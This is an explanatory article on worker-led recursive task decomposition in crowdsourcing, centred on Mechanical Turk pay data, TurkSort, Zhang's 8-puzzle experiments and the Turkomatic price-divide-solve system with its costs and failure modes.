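# Worker-Led Recursive Task Decomposition in Crowdsourcing

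## Paid microtasks and the question of who divides the work

In worker-led recursive task decomposition, the people who do a crowdsourced job also decide how to divide it. Crowdsourcing here means paying a large, changing group of people, mostly strangers to one another, to do pieces of work over the internet. The employer normally divides a large job into small tasks before hiring anyone. Under worker-led decomposition, a worker who judges a task too big can write smaller tasks to replace it, and other workers can do these or divide them again. Other workers later combine the answers. The main example is Turkomatic, a system that researchers ran in 2011 and 2012 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for very small paid tasks.

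### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an 18th-century chess-playing machine that had a human hidden inside. Through the service, a company's software could send out a question that computers answered badly, such as whether two product listings described the same item, and a person would answer it for a few cents.

Amazon called anyone who posted tasks a requester and anyone who performed them a worker. It called each unit of work a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT, which was a self-contained task such as naming the colour of a car in a photo. The requester wrote the instructions, set the reward and the time limit, and chose how many different workers should do the same HIT to compare their answers. Workers looked through a list of HITs, previewed the ones that interested them and accepted only the ones they wanted. Amazon warned requesters that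 workers would skip a task if the reward looked too small for the effort.

After submitting an answer, a worker waited for the requester to approve it. Under the rules in Amazon's *FAQs*, the requester had 30 days to decide, after which the answer counted as approved. Amazon took no part in the decision. A requester who thought that an answer was wrong, or that the worker had ignored the instructions, could reject the answer and pay nothing, and the worker could do little except write to the requester and ask why. Rejections could also shut a worker out of later work, because requesters could restrict their HITs to workers with a good record. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a requester who admits only workers with an approval rate above 95%. These rules made open-ended work riskier than labelling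 photos, since a worker deciding how best to divide a stranger's project had no right answer to aim at and could only guess what the requester would accept.

Amazon's rules also prohibited workers from sharing a HIT's content or their answers with anyone except the requester, or with Amazon itself to report abuse. A worker who wrote instructions for the next person could not expect to discuss them with that person, so the instructions had to include everything the next worker needed to know.

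### Pay and closure

Most HITs paid very little. In February 2010 the most common reward was $0.03, in a sample of 13,449 HIT groups (batches of similar HITs from one requester). Ipeirotis's *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace* draws on hourly records of the market from January 2009 to April 2010, covering 6.7 million HITs worth $529,259 in total, or about eight cents each. A quarter of the HITs paid one cent, 70% paid five cents or less, and 90% paid less than ten. Half of the HIT groups, however, paid more than ten cents per HIT, and 15% paid a dollar or more, because requesters posted low-paying HITs in huge batches and higher-paying ones singly. A worker could therefore find one-off writing or transcription at a better price, though such tasks made up a small share of the total.

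Hourly earnings are harder to establish, since requesters paid by the piece. Ipeirotis estimated $4.80 an hour with a simple queueing model, but called the analysis an oversimplification. Hara and colleagues had better data, from a browser extension that 2,676 workers chose to install. It logged 3.8 million HITs between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker in their sample earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid over $11 an hour, but requesters who paid less posted far more of the work. Workers also spent unpaid time looking for HITs, doing work that requesters rejected, and starting HITs that they gave up. When the researchers counted gaps of up to a minute between HITs as working time, the median pay for a spell of work fell from $3.18 an hour to $1.77.

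That sample is self-selected and dates from some years after Turkomatic, but piece rates worked the same way in 2011. A worker who spent four minutes making sense of a three-cent task was earning 45 cents an hour. Workers had good reason to prefer tasks they could understand at a glance, and the task of dividing up somebody else's project is seldom that easy to understand.

The market closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), with a final 30 days for requesters to approve or reject finished work. Amazon gave no reason beyond an internal assessment, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Krista Pawloski, a worker and an organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said that the market had been in decline for years while rivals drew workers away. Researchers in Switzerland found in 2023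 that up to 46% of its workers were using AI models to do their tasks. Nobody can now repeat the Turkomatic experiments on their original market, and a repeat in its last years might well have measured a mixture of people and language models.

### Workflows and the labour of designing them

In its guidance, Amazon assumed that the requester would divide the work. Its example was a project to categorise 10,000 images, split into 10,000 HITs that hundreds of workers could do at the same time. Such a job needs little design because every piece is the same sort of task, no answer depends on any other, and the results can be combined by filling in a column of a table.

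Speech is harder to divide into small tasks. CastingWords, a transcription company, offered more in total rewards than any other long-running requester in the data Ipeirotis collected. It cut each recording into overlapping segments, paid workers to transcribe them, paid other workers to check the transcripts, and joined the checked pieces automatically. This kind of arrangement, in which several workers complete one job and the results of one task are used in the next, is called a workflow.

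A requester who wanted a new workflow generally had to program it. *TurKit*, by Little, Chilton and colleagues, described a toolkit for doing this. Each HIT cost money and could take hours to come back, so a program that used many of them might run for days, and a crash could lose track of answers already paid for. TurKit stored every answer in a database. After a crash, the program restarted from the beginning and reused the stored answers until it reached the point where it had stopped. This worked only if the program took the same path every time, and users did not always realize that generating a random number could break it. Several also asked for a way to post more than one HIT at a time, not knowing that TurKit already had one. The users were a handful of early adopters of a research tool, and all of them could write code.

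Besides programming the workflow, the designer had to work out what to show each worker and what to pass on to the next. In one of the workflows that Little and colleagues ran, a worker described a photograph of lightning, a second worker improved the description, and other workers voted on whether the new version was better. The text grew from one line to three sentences over six rounds, and the voters rejected the fourth version, which had replaced useful detail with a compliment to the photographer. The same pattern was less dependable for deciphering blurred text, where a bad early guess could lead later workers astray. Designers learned such things by paying for runs and reading the results. Amazon provided a free practice version of the market, but no money changed hands there, and Amazon advised requesters not to expect anyone else to do their tasks. Requesters could use it to check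 that a form worked, but not to find out how a stranger would read the instructions.

Many requesters paid intermediaries to post work for them. Two such firms accounted for roughly a tenth of the market, and Ipeirotis took this as a sign that requesters wanted to check quality and post complex tasks without having to program.

### Three decisions in dividing a job

When a requester wants a 600-word essay on whether a town should reopen its railway station, somebody first has to decide whether to split the job. One person could write the essay in an evening and would probably give it a consistent argument. But no one would accept the HIT at ten cents, and at ten dollars it might attract either a good worker or a careless one. The decision depends on the price and on what the available workers can do in one sitting, as well as on the subject.

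If the job does need splitting, it can be divided into sections on the history of the line, the cost of reopening, the likely passengers and the objections, or into stages, with some workers gathering facts, others writing and others correcting. The resulting set of written subtasks, which is meant to replace the larger task, is called a decomposition. Each subtask has to make sense to a worker who did not write it. "Write the section on costs" is too vague, because the worker also needs to know whether the essay is for or against reopening, how long the section should be, and whether another section already covers the price of new track. A worker's context is what they can see of the overall goal, the other subtasks and the answers so far. Workers with too little context repeat and contradict each other, but reading too much uses up the time that their three cents pays for.

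The remaining decision is how to merge the answers. Software can paste the sections together in order, which costs nothing but may produce an essay with repeated introductions and inconsistent estimates. A worker can do better by reading everything and rewriting much of it, but this can take longer than writing the essay from scratch. Merging is easier if the subtasks were chosen so that the sections overlap little. Splitting by stage also leaves less to join at the end, but each stage has to wait for the one before it, and on Mechanical Turk waiting could take up much of the total time. Little and colleagues found that a one-cent HIT came back in four minutes on average, while better-paid HITs took longer even to start.

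All of these decisions can come up again one level down. The section on costs may be too much for one HIT, so someone splits it into track, staff and trains. Repeated splitting produces a task tree, with the essay at the top and the tasks that people answer directly at the leaves. The answers are then merged back up the tree until there is one essay.

### Who makes the decisions

In the CastingWords and TurKit workflows, the requester made all three decisions. Workers transcribed, wrote, checked and voted, but the program fixed in advance what would happen to their answers. A worker who found an audio segment too long could not split it and pass half to someone else.

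Other systems let workers fill in a structure that the requester had fixed. In CrowdForge (2011), the requester set the sequence of steps, which the system called partition, map and reduce. A worker supplied the content of the partition, such as the section headings of an article, and the software used it to create the next round of HITs. A worker could decide that the essay on the railway station needed a section about noise, but the requester decided whether that section was too big for one person and needed splitting further.

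In Turkomatic, workers judged whether a task was worth doing for a fixed price, solved it if it was and split it if it was not. Workers then did the same with each subtask, which made the process recursive. The requester can describe a job in a sentence or two, put up some money and leave the shape of the task tree to the crowd, without knowing beforehand how many levels it will have. This saves the expert labour of designing a workflow, but it also removes the person who would have noticed that a step made no sense. A vague subtask near the top of the tree affects everything below it, and recursion alone does not ensure that the splitting stops. The approach saves labour only if workers on piece rates, most of whom will never see the finished job, can write subtasks that other workers understand.

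### Factored cognition

The question of who divides the work also matters to factored cognition, a proposal that comes mainly from people concerned with AI safety. The idea is that many people or AI models, each seeing little of the whole problem, can do hard thinking together through small, largely self-contained steps. Someone or something has to write those steps. If only an expert who already understands the whole problem can do so, the method still depends on the kind of broad understanding it was meant to do without. But dividing the problem can also be one of the small steps if an ordinary person can read one task, with little context, and split it into parts that strangers can carry out. Ought, a research organisation, later ran experiments on factored cognition with human participants.

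## TurkSort and the 8-puzzle: letting workers choose whether to split a problem

Sorting is one of the simplest tasks to ask workers to divide, because computer scientists have known good ways to divide it for decades. *Crowdsourcing General Computation* (Zhang, Horvitz and colleagues, 2011) describes TurkSort, a system in which Mechanical Turk workers sorted grey tiles by shade. Workers could sort a list themselves or split it into shorter lists. The researchers wanted people to help direct a computation as well as answer the small questions at the end of it.

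### Quicksort with eight tiles

TurkSort was based on quicksort, a standard sorting method that picks one item as the pivot and compares every other item with it. Quicksort puts items that belong before the pivot in one list and items that belong after it in another, a step called partitioning. It then repeats the procedure on each list until no list has more than one item.

Suppose eight tiles, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 8 (darkest), arrive in the order 5, 2, 8, 1, 6, 3, 7, 4. With 5 as the pivot, seven comparisons produce a lighter list (2, 1, 3, 4) and a darker list (8, 6, 7). In the lighter list, a pivot of 2 separates 1 from 3 and 4. In the darker list, a pivot of 7 separates 6 from 8. One more comparison puts 3 before 4. The sort takes 13 comparisons in total, whereas comparing every pair would take 28.

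The saving depends on the pivot. If the first pivot is tile 1, the other seven tiles all go into the same list, and the job is barely smaller. Picking the lightest remaining tile as the pivot every time takes all 28 comparisons.

Little and colleagues had already used quicksort to show how TurKit worked. In their version, the program picked each pivot at random and made every split, and workers only judged which of two items was better. TurkSort showed workers a page of tasks and let them choose between finding a pivot, partitioning a list, picking out the smaller half of a list, and sorting a list outright. These tasks call for different skills, since a good pivot has to rank near the middle of the list, while partitioning only means comparing each tile with the pivot. Zhang and colleagues thought workers might divide the labour sensibly if they could pick the tasks that suited them.

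### The decision to stop splitting

Every recursive method needs a base case, which is a piece of work small enough to do without splitting it. In ordinary quicksort, the programmer fixes the base case in advance, usually at one item. In TurkSort, the workers set it whenever they sorted a list instead of splitting it. With the eight tiles above, one worker might partition the list around 5, a second might sort 2, 1, 3 and 4 by eye, and a third might choose a pivot for 8, 6 and 7. The recursion would then stop at four tiles on one side and continue on the other. A patient worker could also sort all eight tiles at the start, in which case there would be no task tree.

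The case for leaving this decision to workers is that nobody can be sure in advance how hard a piece will be. A worker looking at the tiles can see that four very different shades will be easier to sort than four nearly identical ones. In the doctoral thesis *Computational Environment Design*, Zhang (2012) adds that the choice lets workers take account of how much effort they are willing to make. Turkomatic later tied the same decision to its fixed price.

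Zhang and colleagues described TurkSort as ongoing work, and their only result is a picture of one list of tiles, which they call "mostly correct" in the caption. They did not report how many lists workers sorted, what the sorting cost or how often workers chose to split. The paper shows that the idea could be implemented, but offers no evidence that workers stopped splitting at a good point.

Some indirect evidence comes from *Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (Marcus, Wu and colleagues, 2011), which tested how long a list workers would sort for one cent. The researchers showed workers 40 squares of different sizes in groups of five, ten or 20. With groups of five and ten, the combined answers of several workers gave a perfect ordering. The groups of five took about 20 minutes and the groups of ten took over an hour. The groups of 20 were still unfinished after several hours, when the researchers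 gave up on them. Workers left alone the lists that looked too long because they could not partition them for somebody else, as a TurkSort worker could have.

Workers' sense of fairness also affected how long a task they would accept. In another experiment, Marcus and colleagues increased the task from comparing one pair of celebrity photographs to comparing five pairs, but still paid one cent. A worker who had earlier praised the researchers on a forum then listed them in its "Hall of Shame".

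In Zhang's later sorting experiments, workers compared two tiles or picked the middle one of three. The program kept splitting lists until each had only one or two tiles, so these experiments did not test the stopping decision either.

### Why sorting is an easy case

A partition has a right answer, and a second worker can check it quickly. Whatever the pivot, both new lists are shorter than the old one, so the splitting must end. Someone sorting the lighter tiles needs no information about the darker ones, and "put these in order from light to dark" is a complete instruction. Software can merge the sorted lists by placing the lighter one, the pivot and the darker one in a row. The essay on the railway station has none of these advantages, and a badly chosen section can be as much work as the whole essay.

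Sorting also works even when the split points are poorly chosen. Zhang, Horvitz and Parkes (2013), in *Automated Workflow Synthesis*, collected a thousand answers to each of their two kinds of question, paying one cent per answer. Workers found both kinds harder when the tiles were close in shade.

| Smallest gap in shade (128-step scale) | Correct when comparing two tiles | Correct when picking the middle of three |
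|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 87% | 69% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 82% |
| 5 or more | 99.7% | 85% |

Workers were much worse at picking the middle tile to use as the pivot. But a bad pivot only makes the next two lists uneven and adds some comparisons. A wrong comparison puts a tile on the wrong side of the pivot, and it stays there because no later step compares it with the tiles on the other side.

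The researchers used these error rates to simulate quicksorts of 20 tiles and looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget. In their starting plan, three workers answered every question. The improved plans used an average of 1.4 workers to choose each pivot and spent the savings on extra comparisons late in the sort, when the tiles left in each list are close in shade. This reduced the average number of pairs in the wrong order by 13%, from 4.23 to 3.66.

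Sorting gets harder when the order is a matter of opinion. Zhang and colleagues warned that workers might struggle to name the middle restaurant in a city, which would make quicksort poorly suited to ranking them. Workers can also contradict each other. One might put A above B and B above C, while another puts C above A. Quicksort skips many comparisons, and Marcus and colleagues found that it gave unpredictable results when workers disagreed like this. They also asked workers to rank a set of animals, plus a rock and a flower, by how much each belonged on Saturn. The rock came near the top in one run, in the middle in another and at the bottom in a third.

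### The 8-puzzle

Workers can sort tiles without knowing each other's plans, but in other jobs a worker who ignores the previous worker's plan may undo it. Zhang studied this problem in the thesis with the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three board that holds eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A player slides neighbouring tiles into the empty square, one at a time, until the numbers are in order. Good solutions often involve moving a tile out of its proper place temporarily, and someone who sees only the current board may be tempted to move it straight back.

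Each worker made one move and earned five cents. A worker could return to the same puzzle only after other people had made five moves. The ten medium puzzles took at least 12 to 16 moves to solve, and the ten hard ones took at least 22 to 26. Zhang stopped any puzzle still unsolved after 100 moves. In one version of the task, workers saw only the current board. In the other, they also saw the previous worker's move and a short explanation of it, and they wrote their own explanation for the next person.

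Workers who saw the previous move and explanation solved all 20 puzzles. Workers who didn't see them solved nine of the ten medium puzzles and five of the ten hard ones. The average number of moves was 38.6 with this context and 55.9 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

Zhang counted every unsolved puzzle as 100 moves, which complicates the averages. The six unsolved puzzles account for 600 of the roughly 1,118 moves made without context. The other 14 took about 37 moves each, slightly fewer than the average with context. That comparison is unfair because those 14 were easier on the whole. The unsolved puzzles would also have needed more than 100 moves if Zhang had let them run. The clearest benefit of the context was that workers no longer got stuck. The figures don't show whether it also saved moves on puzzles that workers could solve without it.

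Zhang explains that, without context, successive workers can return the board to positions it has already been in. A message could break the cycle. In one puzzle, a worker moved the 7 and recommended the next sequence of moves. Some workers passed on advice they had found useful, while others ignored it and suggested something different. Because each worker saw only the latest message, a plan lasted only as long as workers kept repeating it.

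It is harder to know how much of the benefit came from the explanations. Seeing the last move would be enough to stop a worker from sliding the same tile back, and Zhang did not test a version that showed the move without an explanation. Some workers had also worked on their puzzle before. In both versions, an attentive worker could make every sixth move and follow a private plan.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about whether workers can divide a job, because Zhang had already divided the work into single moves and no worker wrote a decomposition. The workers acted one after another, so there were no separate answers to merge, and each could see the whole problem. A skilled player could have ignored the messages and solved the puzzle from the board alone, whereas someone who receives only a written subtask has to rely on it. Bad advice also did little harm in the 8-puzzle,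 since the next worker could reverse a poor move for five cents. Workers did write the steps of a plan in CrowdPlan, a system Zhang describes in the same chapter.

### How much context a worker can use

The messages in the 8-puzzle were short, and the board has only nine squares, so a worker could take in both within seconds. Verroios and Bernstein (2014) point out in *Context Trees* that notes passed from one worker to the next help only while they are short enough to absorb.

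Their own experiment asked workers to judge how important each scene was to a film or a short story, a job with far more to take in. In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man was already dead when they left him in a burning flat. One says that his skin was cold and the other that it was warm. The second officer had just been handling snow, which explains the disagreement. A worker who reads only the passage about the snow cannot know that it matters.

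Verroios and Bernstein had workers summarise a few scenes each, and had others combine the summaries until there was one for the whole work. Another group then rated the scenes with access to the summaries. For the film, the researchers compared the ratings with those of four experienced reviewers. When picking the eight most important scenes or fewer, workers with summaries were three to four times as accurate as workers who saw only four consecutive scenes. For lists of five scenes or more, they did nearly as well as workers who had watched the whole film.

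However, the summaries were expensive. The full process cost $210 for the film, compared with $60 when workers saw only four scenes each. Paying workers to watch all 104 minutes cost $80, so the summaries would be worth paying for only with something much longer than a film.

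## Turkomatic: how price-divide-solve works

TurkSort workers could choose whether to split a list, using a method computer scientists had already worked out. Turkomatic gave workers the same choice with jobs that a requester described in ordinary language, such as writing an essay, where nobody had worked out the parts. Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann built the system at the University of California, Berkeley. They presented an early version in May 2011 in a short conference paper, *Turkomatic* (2011), and described the system again that year at a workshop of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic* (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) gives the fullest account and sets out the price-divide-solve loop.

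### The loop

Turkomatic first showed a worker the requester's description of the task and a fixed price. At this step, the worker only judged whether the task was worth doing for that price. If it was, Turkomatic posted the task for workers to solve; otherwise, it posted the task for workers to divide.

A worker who divided a task wrote two or more easier subtasks to replace it. They also marked the subtasks as parallel, if different people could do them at the same time, or serial, if they had to be done in order. Each subtask then went through the same procedure, starting with the pricing question. Once all the subtasks had answers, Turkomatic posted a merge HIT, in which a worker combined the answers into an answer to the larger task.

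Any of these tasks could be done badly, so Turkomatic could have several workers do the same one independently. Other workers then voted for the best version, and Turkomatic discarded the rest. The number of independent versions is the redundancy, written *r* below. Workers voted on decompositions as well as finished writing, so they could reject a bad plan before anyone carried it out.

In compact form, the procedure is:

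```
PDS(task):
    if a worker says the task is worth the fixed price:
        return BEST(solve the task)

    subtasks = BEST(divide the task)

    if the subtasks are parallel:
        run PDS on all of them at once
    if the subtasks are serial:
        run PDS on each in turn, passing on earlier answers

    return BEST(merge the answers)

BEST(step):
    ask r workers to do the step independently
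    if r is 1, return the only version
    otherwise, return the version that other workers vote for
```

The procedure is not specific to essays. A requester who wanted a travel plan would use the same loop with different task descriptions. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* that one student rebuilt the procedure with a language model in place of the human workers.

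The procedure also does not limit how often workers can split a task. Unlike in quicksort, nothing guarantees that the pieces get smaller. The instructions told workers to write easier subtasks, but "easier" was a judgement that software could not check. The loop ends only when workers have accepted and solved every task at the bottom of the tree.

### An essay on a railway station

Suppose a requester asks for the 600-word essay on whether a town should reopen its railway station, and sets the price at 20 cents and the redundancy at three. The workers' choices in this example are invented, but the order of events follows the loop.

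A worker reads the request and decides that 20 cents is too little for writing 600 words, so three workers each write a decomposition. One suggests an introduction, a middle and a conclusion. Another separates the work into research, writing and proofreading. The third writes four serial subtasks: describe the history of the line, estimate the cost of reopening it, estimate how many people would use the trains, and use these findings to write a verdict. The voters choose the third decomposition.

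A new worker prices the history section and accepts it. Three workers write it, and voters pick one of their versions. The worker who prices the cost section next thinks 20 cents is too little for researching both building work and running costs. Three workers each divide it, and the winning version has two parallel subtasks, one on repairing the track and station and one on running the trains. Workers accept both and solve them at the same time. Three more workers each merge the two answers into a single section, and voters choose among the results.

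Workers accept the passenger section and the verdict without splitting them. Three workers then each turn the four finished sections into an essay. The requester receives the version that wins the vote.

The finished task tree has seven tasks: the whole essay, its four sections and the two parts of the cost section. Workers solved five of them directly and split the other two.

The vote on the opening decomposition mattered most. If the voters had preferred "introduction, middle, conclusion", the next workers would have had to write a middle without knowing whether the essay was for or against reopening. Voters also had to judge plans that nobody had tried, and the faults in a plan may show only when somebody tries to follow it, whereas a reader can usually see that a paragraph is clumsy.

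### Parallel and serial subtasks

The choice between parallel and serial affects how long the job takes. The example above takes 22 rounds, including votes. A round is a set of HITs that workers can do at the same time, all of which must finish before the next round can start. If the worker had marked the four sections as parallel, the job would have taken 13 rounds.

Little and colleagues measured four minutes for a one-cent HIT. At that rate, the serial version would take 88 minutes and the parallel version 52. Both figures are probably too low, because better-paid HITs took longer to start.

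But the faster version would probably produce a worse essay. The worker writing the verdict would not have seen the estimates, and might recommend reopening the station while another worker found that the town could not afford it. The worker who merged the sections would then have to notice the contradiction and decide which section to change. Marking dependent subtasks as parallel can produce answers that do not fit together, while marking independent ones as serial only wastes time. A worker had to foresee such conflicts from the subtask descriptions alone.

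### The price as a stopping rule

Turkomatic offered every subtask at the same price instead of dividing a fixed budget among them. In the example, it offered 20 cents for the whole essay, then for each section, and then for each part of the cost section. The price therefore served as a test of whether to stop splitting. Each split added payments, so a requester could not know the total cost until workers had finished the tree.

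With this test, the requester does not have to define "small enough" separately for essays, travel plans and computer programs. Workers compare the effort with the pay, as they already do when browsing HITs. A requester who wants larger pieces can offer more for each one, and workers should then stop splitting sooner.

Twenty cents was more than most HITs paid, but it covered only two and a half minutes of work at $4.80 an hour, which Ipeirotis estimated as a typical wage. One of the five pieces of the railway essay comes to about 120 words, and looking up the facts for it could easily take longer than two and a half minutes. Workers who applied the price strictly would keep splitting until the pieces were very small, while more generous workers would stop where the essay divided naturally.

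The worker who answered the pricing question might not be the one who did the task. If that worker accepted the price too readily, the next workers got a badly paid job, which they could ignore, as Marcus and colleagues saw workers do with long lists of squares, or do carelessly. Refusing too readily split the task unnecessarily, and the requester paid for the extra HITs.

The loop has no pricing question for merges, although merges near the top of a tree can be its largest tasks. The last merge in the example requires reading four sections totaling 600 words. At 240 words a minute, the reading alone takes two and a half minutes, which leaves no time to remove repetition or reconcile the figures. A worker who finds this too much for 20 cents can refuse the HIT but cannot ask for it to be split. Splitting makes the pieces at the bottom smaller but doesn't shorten the final essay, so the price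 test cannot keep every task small enough for a worker to manage.

### The ten-minute version

The version Kulkarni and colleagues described at the 2011 AAAI workshop had a different stopping rule. Workers split a task if they judged that no one could do it in ten minutes. Quality control was simpler, with a single verifier checking the work, whereas workers in the 2012 version voted on several answers.

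Asking about time has an advantage: the answer does not depend on what a worker thinks of the pay. Two workers who agree that a paragraph takes eight minutes may disagree about whether it is worth 20 cents. But workers choose HITs partly by pay, so a task that passes the time test may still attract nobody. Ten minutes of work for 20 cents comes to $1.20 an hour, about a quarter of Ipeirotis's estimate of the typical wage. Workers answering the price question judge effort and pay together, so a yes is also some evidence that someone will accept the HIT.

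People can also find it hard to estimate how long an unfamiliar task will take someone else. A worker who has never written a program might think a short one takes ten minutes. Asking about price does not remove this problem, because the worker still has to guess the effort before deciding whether the pay is enough.

A single verifier is cheaper than a vote among three answers, because only one person does the work and one person checks it. The verifier has to decide whether the work is good enough, which requires some idea of what the requester would accept. Choosing the best of several versions is easier, but voters given three poor decompositions of the essay would still choose one. A verifier who sees only one decomposition has nothing to compare it with, however, and may approve it simply because it looks reasonable.

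### What workers saw

Most workers joined a job after others had divided it, and a subtask such as "estimate the running costs" makes little sense alone. Turkomatic therefore showed workers the whole decomposition as an indented list, with subtasks below the task they came from. It used colour to distinguish the worker's own task from the rest of the list, which was only context.

For someone working on the track and station in the example, the list would be arranged roughly as follows, with bold type here in place of the colour:

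- Write a 600-word essay on whether the town should reopen its railway station
  - Describe the history of the line
  - Estimate the cost of reopening the line
    - **Estimate the cost of repairing the track and station**
    - Estimate the yearly cost of running the trains
  - Estimate how many people would use the trains
  - Use these findings to write a verdict

The worker can tell from this list that the estimate is for an essay, that the essay has to reach a verdict, and that somebody else will deal with the running costs. The worker does not need to describe the history of the line or guess how many passengers there will be. The workers on a job were strangers who did their HITs separately, so they also relied mainly on the list to pass a plan from one worker to the next.

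Workers needed the colour because the context also contained instructions. A hurried worker could easily mistake "Write a 600-word essay", at the top of the list, for the task, and either write the whole essay for 20 cents or give up the HIT because it looked too large. Showing only the highlighted line would avoid this confusion, but the worker would no longer know which station it was or what the estimate was for.

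Turkomatic's indented list showed later workers where each task belonged, but not why someone had divided the job that way. In Zhang's 8-puzzle experiment, workers could see the previous move and read a short explanation of it, whereas later Turkomatic workers had only the wording of the subtasks. If the person who divided the essay wanted the cost section to compare trains with buses, they had to write that in the description, because later workers would not know whom to ask.

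The list also grew with the tree. Seven lines take a few seconds to read. If workers had split every task in two until there were 32 leaves, the list would have had 63 lines, and reading it would have taken much of the time that 20 cents paid for. Verroios and Bernstein handled a similar problem by paying workers to write summaries, which added considerably to the cost.

Turkomatic was less strict than factored cognition, in which each person sees little of the whole problem. Its workers contributed small pieces but could see the plan for the entire job, which may have helped them write sensible subtasks and answers.

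### What a task tree cost

The price of a finished tree follows from the number of tasks in it. Let *n* be the total number of tasks, *L* the number of leaves and *I* the number that workers split. Every task needs one pricing judgement. A leaf also needs one solving step, while a split task needs a dividing step and a merging step. Each of these steps involves *r* answers and a vote. If a pricing judgement costs *c_p*, an answer *c_s* and a vote *c_v*, the total is:

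```
cost = n·c_p + (L + 2I)(r·c_s + c_v)
```

This cost calculation is reconstructed from the procedure; Kulkarni and colleagues did not publish one. It assumes one worker prices each task, one vote settles each step, and the requester never has to repost a HIT. When *r* is one, there is nothing to vote on, so *c_v* drops out.

In one unsupervised run, workers completed an essay through a tree of seven tasks, apparently five leaves and two splits, the same shape as the railway example. HIT prices in the experiments were $0.05 and $0.20. If pricing and voting HITs cost $0.05 and dividing, solving and merging HITs cost $0.20, the tree costs $2.15 without redundancy and $6.20 with three answers and a vote at every step.

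| Work | Paid answers, r = 1 | Cost | Paid answers, r = 3 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 7 | $0.35 | 7 | $0.35 |
| Dividing | 2 | $0.40 | 6 | $1.20 |
| Solving | 5 | $1.00 | 15 | $3.00 |
| Merging | 2 | $0.40 | 6 | $1.20 |
| Voting | 0 | $0.00 | 9 | $0.45 |
| Total | 16 | $2.15 | 43 | $6.20 |

Even without redundancy, less than half the money goes to solving the leaf tasks, and the rest goes to organising the work and combining the results.

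These totals leave out Amazon's fees. In 2011 Amazon added 10% to each worker's pay, according to lecture slides by Lease (2011), which would bring the totals to about $2.37 and $6.82. Amazon also charged a minimum of half a cent per HIT, which made one-cent HITs poor value according to the blog post *How to Lose Money Using Mturk* (2013). The minimum makes no difference here, since 10% of five cents is already half a cent. Amazon later doubled the fee to 20% (Horton, 2015), which was still the basic rate on Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* page when the market closed. At that rate, the same tree would cost $2.58 or $7.44.

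The shape of the tree affects the cost even for the same number of leaves. If a worker had divided the essay into five parts at once, it would have cost $1.70 without redundancy. Splitting tasks in two until there were five leaves would have cost $3.05, because each extra split needs someone to divide the task and someone to merge the answers.

Replacing a leaf with two smaller ones adds $0.70 without redundancy, or $2.05 with three answers and a vote. A worker who unnecessarily refuses a task at the pricing stage can therefore cost the requester several times the 20 cents on offer. If workers split every task in two until there were 32 leaves, the whole tree would cost $21.95, or $64.25 with redundancy.

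For the $2.15 that the seven-task tree costs, the requester could have paid five cents for the pricing judgement and offered one worker $2.10 to write the whole essay. At Ipeirotis's estimated wage, $2.10 would pay for 26 minutes of work, and a single writer could keep the argument consistent and would have nothing to merge. Such jobs existed on the market. Splitting an essay of this size therefore saved no money, so it was justified only if the result was better, small HITs were easier to fill, or the job was too large for anyone to take on alone.

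Redundancy adds $4.05 to the cost of the tree, and whether it is worth the money depends on how well voters recognise good answers. Suppose a worker does any one step well 90% of the time, a single bad step spoils the essay, and mistakes are independent. The tree has nine dividing, solving and merging steps, so the chance that all of them go well without redundancy is 39%. With three answers to each step and voters who always recognise a good one, the chance rises to 99%. If the voters choose at random, it is still 39%. These rates are illustrative, and real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since three workers who read the same vague subtask may all misunderstand it in the same way.

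## Turkomatic without supervision: how worker-written task trees succeeded and failed

Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann tested whether workers could run the whole process by themselves. They gave Turkomatic more than twenty kinds of request and left the pricing, dividing, solving and merging to the workers. They reposted any HIT still unfinished after five days. On some tasks they varied the redundancy from one to three.

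Most of the runs failed. The researchers did not publish an overall success rate, but they did publish the outcomes of five requests.

| Request | Subtasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Essay on lying | 7 | Workers finished the essay |
| Essay on mistakes | 17 | Workers stopped taking the HITs |
| Java program to reverse a string | None | A worker solved it without splitting it |
| Road trip | 55 | The plan derailed |
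| Department chairs | 5 | Workers produced a list of IKEA chairs |

The two essays are the closest comparison. Workers completed the one divided into seven subtasks and abandoned the one divided into 17. A larger tree has more places where work can stall, but two essays are too few to show whether tree size, topic or chance made the difference.

Reversing a string, such as turning "train" into "niart", takes a Java programmer a line or two of code. The pricing question worked well here because someone who could write the program saw that it was worth the money, and people who couldn't program were free to skip the HIT. But nobody divided the task, so we can't use this success to judge worker-written decompositions.

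A road trip is much harder to divide. The route affects where the travellers sleep, the hotels affect the budget, and the budget may change the route. The division also has no obvious stopping point, because a worker can divide a trip into days, a day into stops, and a stop into places to eat. A tree of 55 tasks, with three parts to every split, would have cost $17.35 without redundancy if workers had finished it at the prices used for the railway essay.

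In the last request, "department chairs" meant the people who head university departments, but by the end of the job workers were listing furniture. "Chairs" is clear enough next to "department", but a worker can easily take a subtask that mentions only chairs to mean furniture. Turkomatic's indented list showed the original request above the subtasks, but that helps only if the worker reads it.

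Only two of the five requests produced what the requester had asked for, and only the essay on lying did so through a decomposition.

### Derailment, cycling and starvation

Kulkarni and colleagues called some of these failures derailment, but their papers define the word differently. One definition is that a job's task tree keeps growing, as the road trip's did when it reached 55 subtasks. The other is that workers lose the original goal and later workers cannot recover it. The list of IKEA chairs fits only this second definition, since workers finished it after five subtasks. The difference affects failure counts, because a tree can stay small and still produce the wrong result.

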